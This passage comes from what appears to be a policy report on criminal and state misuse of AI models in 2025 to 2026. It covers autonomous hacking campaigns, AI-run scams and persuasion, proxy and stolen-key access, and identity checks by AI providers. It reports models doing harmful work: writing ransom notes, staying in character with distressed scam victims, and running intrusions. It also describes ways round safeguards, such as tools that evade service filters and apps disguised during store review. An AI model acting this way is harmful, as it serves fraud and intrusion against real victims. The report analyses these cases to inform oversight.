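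Some of these operations reached more victims by attacking suppliers. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The largest campaign by number of targets came to light in October 2026. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) describes an investigation, which Reuters reviewed, into a Chinese-speaking criminal whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites. The agents breached the sites of over 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, at about $50 per successful intrusion. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the campaign because the attacker had left control panels open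 to the internet.

| Campaign | Targets | Known successes | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Not reported | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | Directed the work closely |
| State-backed espionage, 2025 | About 30 | A handful | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Lone activist, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 | Chose targets, then supervised little |
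| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 | About 50 | At least 3 | Built the tools and joined in some intrusions |
| Website campaign, 2026 | More than 1,200 websites | More than 100 companies | Very little |

In April 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Google had not yet seen wide use of fully automated, mass-scale attacks. But by the autumn, Google's analysts were describing a criminal campaign that exploited large numbers of systems in six hours. According to ITPro, the attacker had taken over an organisation's cloud infrastructure and run a team of AI agents on it.

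In November, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first attack in which AI handled every stage without a person. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the system monitored security updates to popular software, identified the flaw each one fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed the update. The system used both leading commercial models and models the hackers hosted themselves, so the company behind a commercial model would have seen only some of the activity.

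Other cases became public between October and December. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a campaign that used 44 agents against targets in Japan. In December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for its cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

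These reports are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, since failed attacks are less likely to be noticed or written up. The online database *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 published cases from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. It did at least part of the attack work itself in 79 of the 177 cases from 2026, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect greater interest in the subject, because the database includes only attacks that someone reported.

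Running many instances helped these attackers reach more targets. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI agents to work together, rather than for their technical skill.

It is less clear how automation affected the damage to each victim. Anthropic notes in its September report that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. The attackers mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Automation made it easier to look for those weaknesses, so organisations that had been too small or obscure to bother with became worth attacking.

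Automated hacking also failed often. Google's analysts found that fully automated tools left noisy traces, according to Otto. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work. An attacker who can try 1,200 websites for a few thousand dollars can tolerate a high failure rate.

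### Scams and personal attention

Fraudsters have had to choose between emailing many people and tailoring emails to a few. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested whether a model could remove that choice. They sent emails to 101 participants in four groups and counted how many clicked a link. Of those who received generic phishing emails, 12 percent clicked. The rate was 54 percent both for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient and for emails that a model had researched and written by itself. It was 56 percent when a person corrected the model's work.

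The experiment averaged about 25 people per group, too few to detect a modest difference between the model and the experts. The gap between tailored and generic emails is large enough to be convincing. The model was no more persuasive than a skilled person, but it could do the same research for thousands of recipients. A click is only the first step of a fraud, and the participants lost no money.

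Romance-baiting scams take much longer, because the scammer befriends someone online and builds trust over weeks or months before persuading them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of them victims of human trafficking, and five people who had been scammed. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent did nothing but find victims and win their trust by text message. These workers followed scripts, and each handled dozens of conversations at once.

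That work looks easy to automate, and the scammers had started automating it. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. But none described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than a model's API.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win people's trust as well as a human could. For seven days, volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person and the other was an agent built mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam manuals, but kept the friendship platonic. The agent sent short messages with occasional typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer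 to install a harmless app.

Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46 percent) installed the app for the model and about four (18 percent) for the human. They also rated the model as more trustworthy overall, with one calling it "a very good listener", and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages.

The result is striking, but the experiment had few participants, many of them from one university's community. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which could explain some of the gap. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, the experiment shows that a model can sustain a convincing friendship for a week, and that people may prefer its attention to that of a person who has less time for them.

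In April 2026, according to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio was running a real operation on a much larger scale, using Claude to pose as more than 4,700 people on a network of over 20 dating apps. In two weeks the fake profiles sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting. The studio also used real people, about one for every three AI profiles, to make video calls and follow users on social media. It used another company's model to generate suggested messages for these workers.

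The studio would have needed about 117 people to send that many messages by hand, assuming each person sent one every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day. The scam division in Myanmar had more than twice as many people doing this kind of work. Large crime syndicates already operate on this scale, so models would mainly save them labour and make them harder to raid. A small company that could never have hired and managed such a workforce gains much more.

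Both cases were hard to recognise from the text alone. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them. A friendly message to a lonely person is harmless in most contexts. On the dating apps, Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and nothing in a conversation revealed how the studio made its money. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted in its reasoning that users were seriously ill or distressed, but it stayed in character. Knowing who the customer was and what else the customer was doing would have helped Anthropic more here than another filter.

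### Persuasion and radicalisation

Radicalisation is the process by which someone comes to support or use violence for a cause. It usually takes months and involves the person's friends, grievances and sense of identity. Most of the evidence on AI is about whether a conversation changes a person's opinion on a policy question, which is a milder change.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a single written message of about 200 words did. More than a third of the effect remained a month later.

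This supports part of the case for worrying about many instances, because an operator could use them to hold a conversation with each person instead of just sending out a leaflet. But tailoring arguments to each person added less than one percentage point on average. Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

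The participants had agreed to take part and were paid. A political campaign would first have to get people to start a conversation with a stranger and stay in it. The opinions were also ordinary views on public policy, which people can change without changing their friends or way of life.

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremism. In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested whether AI could change belief in them in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. A version without safety restrictions raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version was nearly as effective. A second conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase in belief.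 When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies.

So a model can make someone more likely to believe a false and sometimes hateful story. The study did not test whether people became more willing to commit or support violence, and it included only people who had not made up their minds. It also involved only one conversation with one model.

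*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns that an operator could run thousands of online personas, each with its own history and memory, that join a community and gradually create the impression that most of its members agree. The agents could test different messages and share the ones that worked. The apparent agreement would set them apart from one persuasive chatbot, since people are often influenced by what others around them seem to believe. The article is an argument about what such systems could do, and does not measure whether they change anyone's beliefs.

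Direct evidence of radicalisation by AI is scarce, and the best-known case involved only one chatbot. In 2023 an English court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for entering the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot whose replies encouraged the plan. He had also become psychotic, and nobody was using the chatbot to recruit anyone. There appears to be no published case in which an operator used many instances to draw people into violent extremism.

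The closest examples are two covert operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. In the first, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read roughly 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. The group also used Claude to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. In the second, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria and offer them money for information about Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote in the local dialect, translated the replies and advised on how to continue.

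Both operators gave each target the kind of personal attention a recruiter would. One wanted political influence and the other wanted spies, and Anthropic does not report that either made anyone more extreme. The techniques would suit an extremist recruiter, which is a reason to expect such cases in future but does not show that any have already happened.

### What more instances do not supply

In each of these harms, the model does the repetitive work cheaply, but something else limits the scale. In romance scams, the limit is the number of specialists who can handle the final stage. All 145 insiders told Gressel and colleagues that low-level workers hand the victim to a senior specialist once they have won the victim's trust. The specialist persuades the victim to invest, deals with doubts and runs the fake trading site. Scammers do not want to risk losing weeks of work to a machine's mistake.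 They also have to launder what they steal, which came to more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency over four years, from scams with and without AI. A syndicate that found ten times as many victims would need more specialists and more ways to move the money.

Hackers face a similar limit. They can copy data from a hundred companies in a week, but they still have to work out what it is worth, negotiate with the victims and collect payment. Anthropic found that people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. This limit may not last, because models already do some of this work. In 2025, Claude set ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes.

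The effect of propaganda is limited by how much attention it gets. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. Most of the articles Anthropic examined drew little response from real people. A Turkish technology company ran about a thousand fake accounts to influence politics in Malaysia, and Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread to genuine communities. A campaign in Kenya produced tweets in batches of 50 and did not appear to reach anyone outside its network of fake accounts and paid influencers.

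The propaganda that reached the most people went out through Russian state media and a radio station in the Central African Republic, both of which already had audiences. These operations needed only a few people using Claude as an editor. Using many instances to fill a website with text does not attract visitors.

This is only partly reassuring. Anthropic stopped several of the campaigns early, before they had time to find an audience. It also measured public engagement, such as likes, which would be low even for a campaign that persuaded fifty people to do something dangerous, and which would miss the effect of private conversations like those the Iranian group held.

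Coordination can also help investigators. Anthropic noticed the French network when the network's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Instances that share instructions, servers and schedules leave a common pattern, and more instances give investigators more chances to see it. Apple and Google review the apps in their stores, but the dating-app studio evaded this by adding a feature that changed the app's appearance during review and by giving its apps different internal names so that the companies would not link them.

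### How much computing the attacks used

If these operations had needed a great deal of computing, a cloud company could have found them among its largest customers. None of the published cases includes a figure for computing, but it can be estimated roughly from the number of requests. A request takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token that the model reads or writes.

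Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the estimates below use DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. They assume H100 chips working at a third of the rate that Heim and colleagues assumed for training, or about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second each. For the dating apps, the steps are:

1. If Claude read 2,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation for each message and wrote 50, each message took about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP.
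2. For 2.36 million messages, that makes about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP.
3. Spread over two weeks, this would keep fewer than three H100s busy.

| Operation | Activity | Tokens read and written each time (assumed) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of 2025, at its peak | Several requests a second, taken as 5 | 20,000 and 500 | About 70 |
| Dating apps | 2.36 million messages in two weeks | 2,000 and 50 | About 3 |
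| French fake news network | 8,913 articles | 3,000 and 1,500 | 1, for about 7 hours |
| Scam division in Myanmar, if a model wrote every message | 261 workers, each with 30 conversations of 50 messages a day (assumed) | 2,000 and 50 | About 6 |

The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If Claude has ten times as many active parameters as R1, the espionage campaign would have needed about 700 chips at its peak and the dating apps about 26. But providers can store and reuse the parts of a prompt that stay the same, which would reduce the totals.

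If each of the 1,200 attacks in the October website campaign, including the failures, had cost $50, the campaign would have cost $60,000. At the price that Heim and Egan estimated for a large training run on rented chips, $60,000 would buy about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the EU's training threshold.

A volume threshold would therefore have missed all of these operations unless regulators had set it very low. Even at its peak, and with a model ten times the size of R1, the espionage group would have used fewer than the 1,000 chips at which *Deployment Corrections* suggested checking new customers. A month at its peak rate on a model like R1 would have used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the level at which Seferis and Fist would start to look for hidden training. A threshold of three chips would have caught the dating apps, but also a vast number of ordinary businesses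 that run customer-service chatbots.

The low computing needs also weaken the insiders' claim that trafficked workers are cheaper than AI, at least as a prediction. That claim reflected API prices in 2024 and 2025. A syndicate that ran an open-weight model on six rented chips would instead pay for the chips and someone to maintain them, and it would look like a very small customer to the company renting them out.

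Volume can still be a warning sign for a particular account. Several requests a second for hours is odd for a customer who claims to be a small security firm testing a client's network, and sustained activity of this kind exposed the espionage group. The provider can only recognise such activity as unusual if it knows what is normal for that customer.

The provider also has to connect a customer's accounts. According to Anthropic, one person in rural Bangladesh produced fake news for livestreams by rotating through 29 Claude accounts, which kept each account's use low. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, switching between them to blend in with the real owners' traffic. Checking those customers' passports would have given Anthropic only the names of the keys' owners.

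## Resellers, proxies and other indirect routes, 2025 to 2026

The person using a model can be someone other than the customer on record. The account may belong to a reseller, to a company whose access keys were stolen, or to a stranger who was paid to show a passport. In each case, the company running the model receives the prompts but has the wrong name for the person sending them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips bypasses the developer altogether. The best-documented cases involve Chinese AI laboratories that wanted training data from American models, but the services they used could equally well hide a fraudster or a hacker.

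### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round this ban and generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic said these campaigns broke its terms of service.

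| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
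| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same activity. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

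Few of these accounts, which averaged about 700 exchanges each, would have looked unusual on their own. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and it became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

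The laboratories bought their access from commercial proxy services, which pass customers' requests through accounts held in other names. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Such networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that sell Claude. Anthropic did not normally receive the prompts sent through a platform such as Bedrock, so the evidence was split between companies. Anthropic did not say how many of the network's accounts were among the 24,000.

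In response, Anthropic built classifiers to recognise distillation and tools to find coordinated accounts. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most, and began working to make Claude's outputs less useful for training rival models. Broader identity checks followed in April.

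Anthropic did not publish the records behind its accusations. It also had a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and it used the disclosure to argue for controls on chip exports. But according to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been targets of similar activity, and Google described one attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

The February measures did not end the problem. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Euronext (2026) reported. The operators targeted Claude's skills in software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The campaign averaged 640,000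 exchanges a day over those 45 days, but each account averaged only about 26 a day, which a programmer could easily exceed in a morning.

### The market for proxy access

Chinese developers call these proxies "transfer stations". Qian (2026) argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Anthropic and the White House misread them as a tool of a few laboratories. Professors, students, hobbyists and technology workers use them too, and operators advertise openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao. Users point their software at the proxy's server instead of Anthropic's and pay through WeChat or Alipay, often at 70 to 90 percent below official prices.

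Operators keep prices low partly by collecting free credits from newly registered accounts and by splitting a $200 monthly subscription among several users. Some also buy accounts opened with stolen credit cards. Others cheat their customers by substituting a weaker model. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. On a medical test, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent, while the official version scored about 84 percent. A request sent to a proxy may therefore never reach the company whose model the user thinks they are using.

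The proxy operator can also read and keep everything that passes through its server. Developers told Qian that some operators make their real profit by selling these logs as training data, though nobody has verified how common this is. A laboratory that bought such logs could train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any prompts. Anthropic would see only requests from real programmers, and even a perfect record of who sent them would not identify the laboratory.

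The market has several layers, and most participants work in only one or two. Some register accounts in bulk or supply foreign phone numbers, others run the proxies, and smaller resellers buy wholesale access and sell it on. The company running the model sees the proxy's IP address and the name on the account. The proxy may know its user only as a payer on WeChat or Alipay, so the payment company could well have the best record of who the user is. Neither the proxy nor the payment company has any evident duty to identify the user to an American AI company. Chinese rules forbid unregistered AI services, but according to Qian most small transfer stations escape punishment.

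US export law did not clearly require Anthropic to look past the account holder either. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have excluded any company more than half owned by firms based in countries such as China. Anthropic can enforce this only if it knows which company is using the account.

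Checking each account holder's face and passport would not solve this, because proxies can pay real people to pass the check. Qian describes agents recruiting these people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America, based on informal conversations and desk research. A better-documented precedent is the black market around Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by scanning their irises. Scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya sold there for under $30.

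Identity checks could make this route more expensive without closing it. If a verified identity for an AI account cost $30, identities for 20,000 accounts would cost $600,000, or about four cents per exchange at 700 exchanges per account. A large laboratory could afford that, but a transfer station selling access at a tenth of the official price would find it harder, particularly if Anthropic banned its accounts quickly.

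Anthropic still runs Claude and can refuse a harmful request, so Qian overstates the problem in also writing that the proxy operator, not the American company, controls inference for these users. But Anthropic does lose the link between the request and the person. Qian's stronger point is that someone could divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking steps and send each through a different account. This could be harder to notice than distillation, which is relatively easy to spot because its requests are repetitive.

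### The US advisory and China's answer

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

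According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through developers' own APIs, cloud providers, transfer stations and aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models. Some aggregators automatically obscured information about the user. When a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. StepFun spread its sessions across a pool of employees' accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Such an account could be in a real employee's name but used for a whole department's work.

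The agencies advised AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscribers whose usage is out of proportion to what they pay. They also wanted model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare records, since each sees only part of a campaign. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't name anyone to organise this or explain what legal protection the participants would have. Antitrust law could be an obstacle, as Egan and Heim warned in 2023.

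Another recommendation was to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A company that cannot identify its users would have to pick out suspects by their behaviour, and a distiller can look much like a large business or someone running a benchmark. SecureWorld warns of both false positives and false negatives. It would be easier to avoid giving worse answers to verified customers with a known purpose.

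The advisory is weaker evidence than its detail suggests. The agencies present no direct proof of government involvement and rely partly on what AI companies had already disclosed. Some of the dates are also impossible. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek also seem too few to be the core of a development programme, although the agencies were counting requests to several companies' models. The description of the routes is more convincing, because Qian found the same market from the users' side.

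The next day, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as having no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral and common technique, and said US companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. It accused American companies of abusing their market position by imposing unfair terms, including broad geographic restrictions. The ministry offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

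The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment.

The Commerce Ministry has a point that distillation is legitimate in itself, as the US agencies also say. But the ministry's statement does not address the false accounts or the proxies. Even someone who thinks Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers is unfair could accept that 25,000 accounts in false names make it harder to trace any user, including a criminal.

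### Lawful resellers and gateways

Much indirect access is legal. Gateways such as OpenRouter let a software developer reach many companies' models through one account. Qian distinguishes these gateways from transfer stations because the gateways charge standard rates and have open agreements with the model companies.

The gateway has whatever name and payment details each customer gave. The model company has the gateway's name and prompts from perhaps thousands of people. It may be able to spot a scam in the prompts, but it cannot tell who sent them. Suspending the gateway's account would also cut off every innocent user, so the model company is more likely to ask the gateway to find the person responsible.

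Whether the gateway must identify a customer when asked depends mostly on its contract. Police could demand the customer's name with a subpoena or warrant if the gateway had recorded it and was within their jurisdiction. The reseller duties in the 2024 draft rule never took effect. AI gateways also lack the kind of federal supervisor that lets an American bank rely on another institution's checks.

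An identity check on the gateway's account would identify the gateway but not its users, so the model company would need the gateway to check its own customers too. A less intrusive option is for the gateway to give each user a permanent code and attach it to their requests. The model company could then recognise one person sending thousands of suspicious prompts without learning their name, and the gateway could look up whose code it was if police asked. This would fail if the user was another reseller, or if one person opened many accounts at the gateway.

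### Stolen accounts

A thief with a stolen API key does not need to pass an identity check, because the key's owner has already passed it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia over this kind of theft. It called their network Storm-2139. In its amended complaint, Microsoft (2025) alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials and custom software to break into its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. The claims included racketeering and trespass.

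According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected credentials that customers had left publicly exposed online. Some members wrote tools to get past the service's safeguards. Others adapted these tools and sold access at different price levels, with instructions for making harmful content. Buyers used it mostly to make sexual images, including images of celebrities who had not consented.

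Microsoft's customer records contained the victims' names, so the company had to identify the thieves in other ways. The court let it seize a website central to the operation, and members of the group began to speculate about one another's identities and blame each other in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One sender alleged that a single proxy had over 3,500 users, but Microsoft did not confirm the figure. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. Identifying these people took a lawsuit and a long inquiry, which few victims of a stolen key could afford.

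By late 2026 the trade had grown. In November, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) described underground markets for access to language models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported that victims of the theft included banks, retailers, technology firms and transport companies in the Americas and Asia-Pacific, and that some incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. That sum would pay for 2,000 break-ins at the $50 per successful break-in reported for October's website campaign.

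*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that some victims' bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. It also describes Jet Night, a service that sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. A buyer of such a plan may not know that the access is stolen. The seller may have the buyer's payment details but is very unlikely to report them.

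A sudden bill of $100,000 is easy to notice, and a spending limit would stop it. A thief who takes a few dollars a day from each of a thousand keys is much harder to catch, because each owner's usage stays close to normal. The French-speaking activist's month-long campaign also relied on blending in with normal usage. Stricter identity checks could make stolen keys more attractive, since a verified account is worth more to someone who cannot open one.

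The account holder can help more here than with other indirect routes, because it knows which of its programs should be using a key, from where and for what. It can therefore spot an intruder that the AI provider would mistake for the customer.

### Open-weight models on rented chips

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips, the model's developer has no contract with the user, sees no prompts and cannot close an account. Only the company renting out the chips could identify the customer, but that company normally cannot read the model's output, and the customer can give it false details.

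The landlord's customer may also be very small. Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate for a large training run implies a price of about $5 an hour for each H100 chip. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fits on one H100, so running it at that price would cost about $120 a day. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes in their usual 8-bit form. That is slightly more than eight H100s can hold, so a customer would probably rent two eight-chip machines, for about $1,900 a day. A small business could pay either bill, and a landlord wouldn't ask many questions about a customer spending so little.

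Even under the 2024 draft rule, a US cloud provider would have kept the names of foreign customers who only ran models to itself unless the government asked for them. It would have had no reason to tell the model's developer, who could not have acted on the information.

An account check by the cloud provider would also miss people who use its chips indirectly. The customer might be running a chatbot for thousands of others, or might have rented the chips through a reseller. A hacker can also run agents on a victim's cloud account, as in the six-hour campaign that Google's analysts described, and the provider would then have the victim's name on record.

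Many users of open-weight models buy access from a company that hosts the model instead of renting chips themselves. That company has both the account and the prompts, just as Anthropic does for Claude, so it could check its customers and refuse harmful requests. But a user who dislikes these controls can run the same model on rented chips, which a user of Claude or GPT cannot do.

This route is also linked to the proxies. Anthropic warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger grows if their makers release the weights. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this, and it offered no tests of the distilled models as evidence. Still, if a laboratory did copy a dangerous skill through 25,000 false accounts and then released the resulting model's weights, closing those accounts would no longer help. The only company left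 to ask for a user's name would be the one renting out the chips, and no company would be in that position if the user had bought them.

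## Identity checks adopted by AI companies and clouds, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked some customers for passports, business registrations or both, although no statute requires AI developers to identify their customers as banks must. They ask mainly when a customer wants a more dangerous capability or an account looks suspicious, and they do not check identity for most ordinary use.

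### OpenAI's checks on developers

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking API customers for government ID before they could use its newest models. OpenAI said it did this because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. In the forum thread *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, a developer who tested an unverified account reported that it could not use the latest reasoning models. Customers in OpenAI's top usage tier also had to verify, despite their long record of spending.

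OpenAI has since expanded the process. Its *API Organization Verification* asks individuals for an original, physical ID and sometimes a selfie. A business gives its legal name and address, and may also have to provide a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant can act for it. OpenAI may compare these details with official registers and screen the business for legal and other risks. Some products require the individual check, some the business check, and some both. Customers who fail verification keep their existing access.

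At first, OpenAI let one ID verify one organisation every 90 days, so one person could in theory have verified about four a year. Now each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block those who try to verify more. Anyone who spreads a large operation over many verified accounts therefore needs a different person's ID for each one. The rule does not limit how much one verified account can do.

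### Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026 OpenAI launched a stricter check for people who use its models for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing software or someone planning to attack it. To avoid refusing both, OpenAI relaxed its restrictions for verified users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI added higher tiers, with stronger verification for more powerful tools.

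OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the tiers differ with an example. A user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers only defensive help, while the same model with trusted access writes the attack for use in a test. The user then asks to run it against a live site. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the tool and tries it on a practice server. OpenAI trained this first Cyber model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, so the identity check mainly affected which requests the model would accept.

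OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Its Blue tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The Red tier, normally open only to organisations, adds penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key before starting an ID check, which OpenAI runs through Persona, an identity verification company. The checks also cover signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

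OpenAI originally planned to require individual members to use a hardware key from 1 September 2026, but later gave existing members until 1 October, according to its help pages. The key stores a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. Organisations have a separate process. For its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires separate approval and accepts requests only from IP addresses on an agreed list. Members of either tier may not resell their access or pass other people's requests through it.

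Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that the keys prevent full automation. That would be an obstacle to running many instances, but it seems to apply mostly to individuals, because OpenAI's instructions let approved organisations send requests from their own software. Even for individuals, the published requirements do not limit how many agents a member can start after signing in.

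### Anthropic's ID and selfie check

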